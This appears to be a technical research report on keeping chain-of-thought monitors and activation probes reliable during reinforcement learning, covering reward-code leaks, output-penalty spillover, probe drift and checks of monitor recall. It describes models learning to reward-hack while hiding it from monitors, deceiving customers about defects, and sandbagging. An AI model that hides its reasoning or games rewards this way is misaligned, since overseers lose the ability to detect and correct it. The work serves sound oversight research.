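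If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, any difference between the two versions' scores reveals a leak. Language-model graders often give the same input different scores, so the program has to grade each version several times and compare the averages. If repeated grades have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of n grades has a standard error of √(2/n). Detecting a half-point shift at two standard errors therefore takes 32 grades of each version.

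Very weak effects are much harder to find this way. One possibility Redwood raises about OpenAI is that access to the reasoning changes the score by one point on a ten-point scale only 1 percent of the time. If all those changes went in the same direction, the average would shift by 0.01 points, and detecting that would take about 80,000 grades of each version.

The choice of alteration matters too, because replacing one dull paragraph with another may leave the score unchanged even if the grader reads the text. Inserting a confession of cheating is more likely to change the score, and a developer worried about another subject, such as hidden goals, should insert text about that.

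A developer can avoid the noise by comparing the grader's input instead of its score. The program alters the reasoning, rebuilds the input and checks whether anything in it has changed. If it has, some of the reasoning is reaching the grader, even if it has no measurable effect on the score yet. The grader isn't receiving the reasoning in that episode if the input stays identical. This comparison needs no calls to the grader, so it takes little compute even on 30,000 episodes. It also catches reasoning that the reward code has shortened or reformatted, which a search for the exact text could miss.

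The best time to run these checks is before an environment enters training. Redwood acknowledges that this is harder than auditing a finished run, because developers may not yet have a representative sample of environments. But it estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours. It also estimates that a process for catching most faulty environments in advance would have taken a couple of weeks to set up.

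## Finding indirect pressure on a withheld monitor

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can lose recall even when no reward function reads it, because the reward depends on the output and the output depends on the reasoning. An audit of reward inputs can't detect this indirect pressure, because it only finds graders that read the reasoning directly.

A withheld monitor is under optimization pressure whenever misbehavior that it scores as innocent tends to earn more reward, even if nobody intended this. It can also get worse without pressure, because the policy has changed since the monitor was built. A developer can often repair an outdated monitor, but if there is pressure, training will keep favoring misbehavior that the repaired version misses.

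### How a penalty on outputs changes the reasoning

The OpenAI researchers who warned against penalizing a chain of thought proposed training only against monitors that read the output. Drori, Marks and colleagues show in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) that this can still make the reasoning harder to monitor. They call the effect feedback spillover and trace it to the policy gradient.

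Let c be the policy's reasoning and o its output. The policy writes c with probability π(c), then o with probability π(o|c). Let T be the task reward and P the output penalty, written as a negative number. The text term of the policy gradient then splits in two:

E[(T + P) ∇log π(c)] + E[(T + P) ∇log π(o|c)]

The left half changes the reasoning, and it contains P even though P depends only on the output. If a kind of reasoning tends to come before penalized outputs, the update makes it less common. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover.

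Suppose a rigged answer earns 1 point, and a judge subtracts 1 point if the final explanation mentions the rigging. At first, the policy's reasoning mentions the rigging in 90 percent of its hacks. The explanation mentions it 60 percent of the time when the reasoning does, and 10 percent of the time when the reasoning doesn't. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning therefore earn 0.4 points on average, and the others earn 0.9. In the idealized training described earlier, the odds that the reasoning omits a hack grow as exp(0.5·t), rising from 1:9 to 1:1 at t = 4.4. The recall of a monitor that detects only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 90 to 50 percent, although the reward code never took the reasoning as input.

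This pressure can fade. If the policy learns to leave the rigging out of its explanations regardless of what it wrote beforehand, reasoning that mentions the rigging once again gets the same reward as reasoning that doesn't, but nothing then pushes the policy to start mentioning it again.

The right half of the formula is supposed to change only the output. However, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a behavior learned for outputs can carry over to the reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric feedback spillover.

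They propose a remedy for each problem. Reward targeting removes P from the left half, so only the task reward changes the reasoning. In the example, open and silent reasoning would then both earn 1. Mind and face, the other remedy, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. The two models share no weights, so habits the second learns can't carry over to the first.

### Loss of monitorability in three settings

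Drori and colleagues tested small Qwen models in three settings, with ten runs of each arrangement. They never trained against the monitor that read the reasoning. The table shows the effect of the output penalty, then of both remedies together.

| Setting | Effect of the output penalty | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in a terminal, where the only reliable method is to read the answer from the checking program | The monitor detected this less often, though nearly all answers were still correct | Full recovery, with a high reward |
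| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing the derivative out in full | The full derivative disappeared from the reasoning | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Questions with a hint that gives away the answer | The reasoning mentioned the hint much less, though the model still used it | Detection stayed near the level without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero |

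The remedies helped in the first two settings. In the third, each remedy alone also kept the hints visible but lowered the reward.

A reader objected that the factoring task doesn't show any hiding. The unwanted behavior is writing out the derivative, so if the derivative is missing from the reasoning, the behavior has stopped. The researchers agreed and now describe the task as a case where an output penalty greatly changed how a model reasons. Misbehavior did become harder to detect in the terminal and hint settings, but only the terminal setting also had a practical remedy.

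An earlier note from the same project, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, reports results on a simpler terminal task that the model could not solve honestly. A judge penalized any mention in the output of reading the checking program. After 10,000 episodes, the model passed 82.6 percent of the time, about 11 percentage points less than without the penalty. In one run of 40,000 episodes, the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pass rate reached 87 percent. Short experiments may therefore understate the problem, though a single run is weak evidence.

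A commenter asked how hard the researchers had worked to get the effect, since a result that took many attempts would be reassuring. The researchers replied that penalties on particular phrases worked on the first try, but that they had to try a few different prompts for the judge before its output penalty behaved sensibly.

In all these tasks, the models could leave the incriminating part out of their reasoning and still succeed. Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict earlier findings that models rarely hide reasoning they need to complete the task. Output supervision is therefore a greater threat to monitoring simple shortcuts than to monitoring misbehavior that requires extensive reasoning.

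### Effects on unseen tasks

Using output penalties in only a few environments may not limit the damage, because the change in reasoning can carry over to tasks outside the training. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites this finding from a study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with extra information that the model was supposed to ignore, such as a leaked score or a user's opinion, but the reward favored using it. In each experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B on three of the sets and 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth set, rotating which set they held out. They also tested every model on medical questions in which a user held a dangerous false belief.

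Some runs penalized reasoning that revealed the hack. On the training tasks, the models from these runs hacked at close to the maximum rate, while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. Detection also stayed near zero on the omitted set and the medical questions. Other runs penalized only the summary the model wrote after its reasoning, and they showed the same pattern on unseen tasks, including the medical questions.

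Each published curve is the clearest of four runs, so the curves don't show how often this happens. The effect was weaker when the test questions had a different format from the training questions. With Qwen3-8B and a penalty on reasoning, it appeared for two of the four omitted sets but not clearly for the other two. The penalty on summaries was stricter than the one on reasoning, so the runs don't show which penalty does more damage at equal strength.

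Testing the monitor only in the penalized environments isn't enough, because its recall may have fallen in environments where no one penalized anything.

### Flawed rewards without a penalty

Monitors of reasoning can also perform badly when the reward doesn't penalize mentioning misbehavior. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compares two copies of each model trained on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and the other with a flawed one. The flawed reward favored answers that exceeded a word limit, ratings that preferred whatever a Gemini model had written, or code that passed only some of the tests.

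A monitor reading only the reasoning flagged 18 percent of the hacks, averaged over three models and three tasks. Model copies trained on correct rewards met the definition of a hack about 5 percent of the time on average, so the flawed rewards caused most of the hacking. Replacing the monitor with a weaker one made only a modest difference, probably because the reasoning contained little sign of the hacks.

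The result does not require a conflict between prompt and reward. The flawed rewards contradicted the original prompts, but when the prompts no longer stated a word limit, the monitor did worse on two of the three models and better on the third.

These results seem to involve little pressure on the monitor. In the word-limit and coding tasks, every successful hack earned the same reward whatever its reasoning contained, so the reward did not directly favor hidden hacks over open ones. More likely, the monitor missed these hacks because the models could learn them without discussing them. It had never been able to detect such hacks, and training made them common.

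Training for shorter reasoning is different because a length penalty favors reasoning that leaves things out. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had a judge rate how complete and readable its reasoning was. After 200 steps, the average rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, with smaller drops on two other sets. These ratings don't measure the share of misbehavior a monitor catches, so they show only that the reasoning gives a monitor somewhat less usable information.

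Anwar and colleagues also tried to reverse such losses with a reward for reasoning that predicts the output. They sample several answers to a prompt and compare how likely each output is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other answers:

reward = [ log π(o|own c) − log(average of π(o|c) over all the sampled c) ] / length of o

Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.275, so the bracket equals log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. A further constraint limits how much the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning can change, to discourage the model from developing a private code.

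This recovered 56 percent of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the savings in length. In a different model, which had learned to hide hacks from a monitor used in its reward, recall rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while the false-positive rate rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The method trains on the chain of thought, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids. Anwar and colleagues argue that it gives the model no feedback from any particular monitor, but they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee the model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

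The experiments so far used rewards designed to cause trouble, and ordinary training may be much less harmful. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compared leading models and found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use. It also found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. However, monitorability could still fall seriously in a few faulty environments without much effect on the average across many tasks.

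### Models that have read about the monitor

A model can also learn about its monitor from text. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) tested this without reward. They trained models on invented documents until the models tended to hide known product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more of these documents, and another on documents in which a monitor reads the model's reasoning and detection leads to shutdown. Both copies trained on the same number of documents, and neither trained on examples of reasoning.

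The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b as shares of all its responses. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Detected deception | Undetected deception | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7% | 1.7% | 96% |
| Trained on documents about monitoring | 12.0% | 25.7% | 32% |

Total deception fell from about 46 to 38 percent, but the monitor missed most of the remaining deception. In scenarios where the product had a defect, undetected deception rose from 3.1 to 50.9 percent. It rose in all eight models that Haskins and colleagues tested.

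The effect was weaker on a harder task, in which the model had to work out how to send stolen credentials to an outsider. Detection fell by 7.4 percent on turns where gpt-oss-120b did this, compared with 22.5 percent on its other turns. This fits the finding that models have more trouble hiding reasoning they need.

Haskins and colleagues also measured how well each model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing it in the third person. Detection fell more for models that followed these instructions better (a correlation of 0.80 across the eight models). In a separate experiment on coding problems with a loophole, they included a reasoning monitor in the reward. Models that had read about the monitor learned to hack without detection about 40 percent faster than controls.

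These experiments show that knowledge of monitoring can reduce a monitor's recall in a model that already tends to deceive, but not that this happens in ordinary models. Haskins and colleagues point out that the documents gave the models far more concentrated exposure than ordinary web text would, and that their monitor was probably simpler than those in real use. They also can't tell how much the models reasoned from what they had read and how much they just learned to avoid a topic.

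A commenter suggested a more innocent explanation. The model's instructions prohibited disclosing internal information to outsiders, and the model may have applied this rule to its reasoning once it believed someone else was reading it. The monitor would lose the same information either way, but what developers should expect in other tasks depends on the explanation. Probes could help by showing whether the model still represents the defect internally when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

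Knowledge may be less dangerous to probes. In *Out of Context Obfuscation*, models evaded a lie-detection probe only when researchers had taught them a concrete method and given them a strong incentive.

The damage to monitors of reasoning may also be reversible. Anwar and colleagues used their method on three models with degraded reasoning, including one degraded by synthetic documents. They report recovering most or all of the lost monitorability.

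### Habits copied from earlier models

If training has made one model's reasoning less open, a new model that learns from its transcripts might also reason less openly. A clean reward function would not prevent this. The worry is reasonable given Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview learned from earlier models.

The closest evidence comes from an attempt to make reasoning more open. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a language model compared high- and low-scoring answers from a finished run and described what the reward seemed to favor. A new copy of the original model then trained with this description in half of its prompts. The update left out the description but kept the reasoning the model had written with its help. The model learned to discuss the reward even without the description, and the monitor's recall rose from 18 to 85 percent on average.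 The monitor also raised more false alarms on some models trained with correct rewards.

So a model can learn habits of disclosure from transcripts written under different conditions. It could plausibly learn habits of omission the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that. The model learned from its own prompted answers, weighted by the reward, whereas a new commercial model may copy an older model's transcripts directly. It is therefore still a conjecture that models inherit such habits from earlier generations.

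A direct test would start with two teacher models that differ only in whether a grader saw their reasoning during training. Researchers would train identical students on transcripts from each teacher, then give both students the same reinforcement learning on a task with a known loophole. If the monitor had lower recall on hacks by the exposed teacher's student than on hacks by the other student, the grader's effect would have passed through the transcripts. The researchers would need to match the transcripts for length, since shorter reasoning alone could lower recall.

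### Monitors built on prompted misbehavior

Developers often build a monitor before they have any natural misbehavior to train it on, so they prompt a model to misbehave and train the monitor on the results. Hacks that emerge from reinforcement learning may look different. According to Zhou and Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss them.

The biography probe of Wong and colleagues is a possible example, since its recall was much lower on the inventions that emerged in training than on prepared data. But the probe was also part of the reward, so some of the drop may have come from the model learning to evade it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide a counterexample. They trained their monitor on synthetic examples and it still caught every later hack, though they chose the threshold after seeing the new outputs.

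The evidence suggests that a withheld monitor is at risk of indirect pressure, but doesn't establish how large that risk typically is. A developer can measure it by running the monitor on hacks from a training run in which the monitor had no role. If recall is already poor on the first hacks that emerge, the monitor's training examples are a more likely cause than indirect pressure.

### Monitors that go stale

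Probes have an additional problem, because any further training can move the activations they read. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this in updates that never used the probes. Duan trained simple probes on two open models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information in prompts, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in twelve ways.

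The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute and memory by training only a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
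|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, 57 percent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8 percent of the probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning dealt directly with personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

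The information was usually still in the updated model. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on that model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the original probe. This repaired all 111 stale cases tested. A case counted as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose back above 0.70.

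Duan's main results are for probes applied to prompts, so they may not hold for probes that detect misbehavior in a model's own answers. In a small check, performance fell by about 0.08 for probes applied to responses, compared with 0.03 for those applied to prompts. Even so, a fall in a withheld probe's accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence of optimization pressure, because accuracy often falls without it.

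A monitor can also fail because someone installed it wrongly. Zhou and Tao validated a probe at the end of the model's code, where it separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.775. During training, the program read the probe later, after an added exchange asking whether the model had been truthful. The score there was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so training can't have gradually pushed it down after recording began. All three runs ended with at least 95 percent hacks, and someone who saw only the final scores might blame evasion.

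### Telling pressure from ordinary change

The most informative test compares the monitor's recall in two runs that differ only in the suspected source of pressure. A developer who suspects a penalty on outputs can train one policy with the penalty and one without it, then label a sample of hacks from each. If recall falls from 90 to 70 percent without the penalty and from 90 to 30 percent with it, the penalty explains about 40 points of the loss and ordinary change during training explains about 20. If recall falls to 70 percent in both runs, there is no sign of pressure from the penalty.

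The paired runs need several seeds, because in one arrangement of Zhou and Tao's experiment, the final hacking rate ranged from 16 to 94 percent depending only on the seed. They also need enough labeled hacks. With 100 from each run, the standard error of the difference in recall is around 6 or 7 percentage points, before counting variation between seeds.

A cheaper check uses logs from a single run. Let m be the withheld monitor's suspicion score and R the total reward. In the idealized training described earlier, the average suspicion score among hacks changes at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and score:

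rate of change of average m among hacks = Cov(R, m), measured among hacks

A negative covariance means that less suspicious hacks earn more reward, so training will tend to reduce the monitor's recall. In the example with open and silent reasoning, m is 1 for open reasoning and 0 for silent reasoning. The covariance at the start is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.9), or −0.045, so recall initially falls by 4.5 percentage points per unit of training time. If all hacks earn the same reward, the covariance is zero. Developers should calculate the covariance separately for each problem, because the update compares answers to the same problem.

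This check can reveal pressure before recall has fallen much. It requires reliable labels for the hacks, and it misses habits that spread through shared weights and anything the model has learned from documents. Drori and colleagues' remedies can help locate the cause in those cases. If reward targeting restores recall, the pressure probably came through reasoning that preceded rewarded outputs. If recall recovers only when separate models write the reasoning and the output, shared weights are the more likely cause. The right way to test the effect of knowledge of monitoring is to compare models that were given equal numbers of documents on different subjects, as Haskins and colleagues did.

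Where probe scores drop across layers is another clue. Fine-tuning without a monitor weakened Duan's probes at most depths, while a probe penalty in Wong and colleagues' runs lowered scores mainly at and near the penalized layer. A sharp drop around the layer of a supposedly withheld probe would therefore be a reason to search the reward code again. But the evidence for this localized drop comes from a single model, so a broad drop doesn't rule out pressure.

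Whether a probe can be repaired is a poor test of whether it was under optimization pressure. Repair was easy in Duan's experiments, which involved no pressure. But a new threshold might also have restored much of the recall that Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor lost when it was used directly as a penalty in the training loss, because the monitor still ranked hacks above honest passages.

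## Checking that the monitor still detects misbehavior

When a monitor raises no flags, either the policy is behaving well or the monitor is missing its misbehavior. Suppose a developer samples 128 answers from a finished policy and 90 percent of them, about 115, are hacks. If the monitor's recall has fallen to 1 percent, the developer should expect about one flag. A policy that never hacks would also produce about one flag if the monitor had a 1 percent false-positive rate, so the developer can't tell the two policies apart by counting flags.

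### The same reading from very different policies

Zhou and Tao ran into this problem in October 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on short Python problems. The reward depended mainly on one test that the model could see. They held out two more tests per problem and counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a held-out one. The usual hack just returned the answer to the visible test.

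They first tested four monitors on 256 answers from late in an unmonitored run, half of them hacks and half correct. A probe reached an AUC of 0.775, and two scores based on the timing of the model's decisions reached 0.751 and 0.732. These three passed. The fourth monitor, a judge, scored 0.505, barely better than guessing, so they didn't use it in training.

The timing scores are based on the idea that when an easy hack is available, a model's answer is set almost from the start of its reasoning. The program cuts the reasoning short, makes the model answer immediately several times, and counts how often those answers match the code the model eventually wrote. One score, self-commitment latency (SCL), combines five cuts between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the reasoning. The other, Cut, uses only the cut at 25 percent. An answer lost reward if its score was above the average for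 its problem, but no gradient passed through either score.

Zhou and Tao sampled 128 answers from each policy after 120 steps. The first row gives the SCL score for a policy trained without a monitor.

| Score used in the reward | Seed | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| SCL | 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
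| Cut | 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

A developer who saw only the median scores could not have known which policies were hacking. The median was zero in all six monitored runs, although the share of hacks ranged from 9 to 94 percent. The averages would not have helped either. Among the Cut runs, the one with 93 percent hacks had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two. The low scores are partly due to the design of the penalty, which compared each answer only with others to the same problem and so made a score of zero easy to reach.

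The probe mentioned earlier failed because the training program read it after an added question instead of at the end of the code. A developer can catch this mistake before training by running known hacks and honest answers through the actual training program and checking that their scores differ.

The study used one model and a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, in a setting where earlier work had found hacking and probe evasion to be common. Three seeds per monitor are enough to show that the same reading can accompany very different behavior, but not how often this happens or whether SCL or Cut works better. Even if all three runs with one score had led to hacking and none with the other had, a split that extreme would occur by chance 10 percent of the time. The policies that hacked little at step 120 might also have hacked more with further training.

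### Measuring behavior without the monitor

The held-out tests revealed the difference between these runs. The first check is therefore to measure misbehavior independently of the monitor, then use the results to calculate the monitor's recall.

The sample has to include answers that the monitor didn't flag, because the flagged answers can't show how many hacks it missed. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 10,000 answers, and a reviewer finds that 90 of the flagged answers are hacks. The reviewer then reads 300 random answers from the 9,900 that it didn't flag and finds 6 hacks, or 2 percent. At that rate, the monitor missed about 198 hacks, so its recall is about 90 out of 288, or 31 percent. With only 6 hacks in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 55 percent, but even at 55 percent the monitor would miss nearly half of the hacks.

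Independent labels have errors too. Under the rule that Zhou and Tao used, an honest program with a bug counts as a hack if it passes the visible test, and a program that memorizes enough answers counts as honest. In one SCL run, 86 of the 113 programs labeled as hacks did not simply return the visible test's answer, and nobody has established what they did instead.

A second reviewer can catch misbehavior that fixed rules miss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered a hacking model away from cheating by adjusting its activations as it wrote, then had a separate language model review its answers. The number of answers containing code that attacked the test program fell from 24 of 64 to zero at each of the five steering strengths they reviewed. But some of the steered answers contained memorized test outputs, and at least one passed the tests that way.

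### Scoring the same text with old and new activations

If the monitor is a probe, the developer can next check for representation drift by running the trained model and a fixed older model on the same text.

Zhou and Tao did this with their probe, reading it at the end of the code, where it worked. They averaged its score over each policy's 128 answers, once with the policy's own activations and once with those of a reference model trained without a monitor. With the policies' own activations, a run with 88 percent hacks averaged 0.25 and a run with 16 percent hacks averaged 0.54, although more hacking should give a higher score. With the reference model's activations, the three runs with few hacks averaged below 0.25, and the seven runs with many hacks averaged above 0.32. Zhou and Tao don't treat either reading as proof of good behavior, and ten runs are too few to set a threshold, but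 the reference model gave the more useful reading here.

In the run with 88 percent hacks, the probe's score fell from 0.61 to 0.25 on the new activations, even though that run's reward used SCL and not the probe. This fits Duan's finding that probes can become outdated without any pressure to evade them.

The developer should calculate both recall at the old threshold and AUC, because recall can collapse while AUC stays high, as in the direct-penalty runs of Ustaomeroglu and Qu. When this happens, the monitor may never fire at the old threshold, which AUC alone doesn't show, but it might only need a new threshold, so the developer shouldn't discard it because of low recall alone.

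This check can miss new kinds of hack if the text contains only examples of old kinds. Even on new text, a hack the probe has never been able to detect will score low under both sets of activations. The check also can't be used on a judge, because a judge doesn't read activations.

### Comparing monitors that read different signals

Another check is to run several monitors on the same answers, with each monitor reading different parts of the output. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors that see only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or everything. The results can differ a lot. Among the models compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to monitor from its reasoning but relatively easy to monitor from its actions. OpenAI's researchers also mention a few cases from their training runs in which text in a model's final answer misled a monitor, and suggest combining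 monitors with different views.

A probe can usefully supplement a monitor of reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) trained open models with a reward that combined the task and a reasoning monitor. One environment had programming problems with honest solutions, and in the other only hacking earned the reward. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still hacking. Linear probes on the activations behind that reasoning still had high recall after the monitor had failed.

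This is good evidence for putting one monitor in the reward and holding back another that reads a different signal. It is weaker evidence about a probe that is part of the reward, since these policies gained nothing by evading the probes. The paper also found that hacking made the activations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer, which is another reason to test a probe at the exact position where it will be used.

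Agreement between monitors is only reassuring if they tend to miss different hacks. The three spare judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments would not have helped much, because they lost accuracy along with the judge used in the reward. A developer should also confirm that a monitor meant to be separate from the reward did not affect it, for instance by altering only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

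### Estimating whether two monitors fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for the chance that two detectors both miss. If p and q are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = pq + ρ · √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

If two monitors each miss 20 percent of hacks and their misses are independent, 4 percent of hacks get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, so 12 percent get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that this formula applies only when both monitors see the same inputs. Testing each monitor on a different set of hacks doesn't show how often they miss the same one.

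With labeled hacks, a developer can directly count the hacks that both monitors miss. The table gives made-up counts for 100 hacks from before training and 100 from after. Monitor A was part of the training reward, and monitor B was held out.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 20 | 70 |
| B misses | 20 | 50 |
| Both miss | 12 | 45 |
| Both would miss if independent | 4 | 35 |
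| Correlation between misses | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The number of hacks that both monitors miss has almost quadrupled, even though the correlation has fallen slightly. These joint misses matter more than the correlation, and the developer has to count them using hacks from the trained policy.

General measures of agreement can be even more misleading. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open models on finding deliberate flaws in code. Developers often group monitors whose scores agree least, but agreement between two monitors barely predicted the gain from combining them (a correlation of 0.05). Good monitors agree because they find the same real flaws, while poor ones disagree because they make different mistakes. Pairing models from different families didn't measurably improve detection, and no group chosen for low agreement beat the best single monitor on a second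 set of attacks.

These monitors weren't used in training, so the study doesn't show which second monitor would still work after a policy learns to evade the first. But it suggests that using models from two companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One pair from different companies gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

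### Training a fresh probe

If an old probe has stopped working, the developer can train a new one on labeled hacks and honest answers from the new policy. If the new probe works, the activations still contain information that distinguishes hacks from honest answers. Fel and colleagues tried this with a number puzzle in which the policy could cheat by looking at a prohibited file. The new probes scored 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, at every stage of training, even where the original probe had become less reliable.

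A fresh probe needs labels, so it can only learn the kinds of hack that the developer has already found. It may also learn something trivial. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected hacks almost perfectly when the hack was a value copied from the prompt, which anyone could see by reading the answer. A developer should compare a new probe with a simple text search before concluding that the probe has found anything deeper.

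Testing a monitor on unfamiliar data helps show whether it still detects misbehavior. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks on which human reviewers and carefully prompted language models often did no better than chance at analyzing a model's reasoning. High scores on familiar data often came from shortcuts specific to that data, and no method, including probes, was best across the tasks.

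### Repeating the run with other seeds

The last check is to train the policy again with different random seeds. If Zhou and Tao had tried Cut only with seeds 1 and 2, they would have seen hacking at 13 and 9 percent, and could reasonably have concluded that the penalty worked. With seed 0, hacking ended at 93 percent. If the policy learns to hack in a third of runs, there is a 30 percent chance that three runs will all miss it. With eight runs, the chance is about 4 percent.

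Repeating a run with different seeds can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. The three probe runs gave very consistent results because the training program read the probe at the same wrong position each time. A company that can afford only one full-size run will have to repeat the experiment on smaller models, which may learn different hacks.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI has a standing set of tests for whether monitors can detect what its models are doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behavior, so it depends on both the model and the monitor. The set contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and they are of three types:

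- Outcome-property evaluations use behavior that the developers can verify. In one, the coding task is impossible, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.
- Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution. When a model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of those routes in its reasoning.
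- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.

Intervention evaluations need special scoring because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks option D 25 percent of the time without a hint and 85 percent of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 percent of the D answers. A monitor gets a perfect recall score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71 percent of them. This threshold is lenient, since the true share could be higher.

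The overall score, called g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Flagging at random half the time scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

The researchers preferred g-mean² to F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, because F1 changes with how common the misbehavior is. A monitor with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.99 if half the answers are bad, but only about 0.66 if 1 percent are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Researchers can therefore use g-mean² to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but it doesn't show that half the flags would be false in the second case.

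The researchers deliberately made models harder to monitor to test whether the evaluations would detect the change. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score fell sharply. They penalized another for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, which was small. They suspect the topics rarely came up in training. An average over many evaluations can easily hide a narrow loss like this, so a developer should look at each result separately.

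The score can also fall when monitoring hasn't become any harder. Late in a large training run, the score seemed to drop on an evaluation that tests for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, attribute the drop to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so many of the supposed cases were ordinary mistakes with nothing for a monitor to find. The researchers now use 60 percent of the samples to select problems where changing the prompt had a clear effect, and the other 40 percent to score the monitor. Under this method, too few problems qualified after step 600 to report a score.

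Guan and colleagues also leave out process and outcome-property results with fewer than three positive cases. That threshold is low, since a monitor with 50 percent recall would catch all three cases one time in eight. They say OpenAI will publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognize them, and that better-behaved models provide fewer examples of misbehavior for testing.

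### Restoring a monitor that has failed

Repairing a probe may take only a new threshold or a refit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest making these repairs periodically during training, but they haven't tested whether the probe would then keep working as a direct loss penalty.

If the model's reasoning no longer mentions its hacks, changing the monitor won't help much, and the developer has to change the model. In the most detailed attempt, an October 2026 study, Anwar and colleagues reward the model for reasoning that predicts its output, as described earlier. Their coding model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the one whose hacks the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the time.

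They trained this policy both with and without their constraint on changes to the outputs. As a control, they rewarded some policies only for writing longer reasoning. The last two columns below show their average rates applied to 1,000 answers.

| Policy | Hacks | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed hacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 851 | 4 |
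| With the constraint | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 167 | 29 |
| Without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 49 | 179 |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 619 | 11 |

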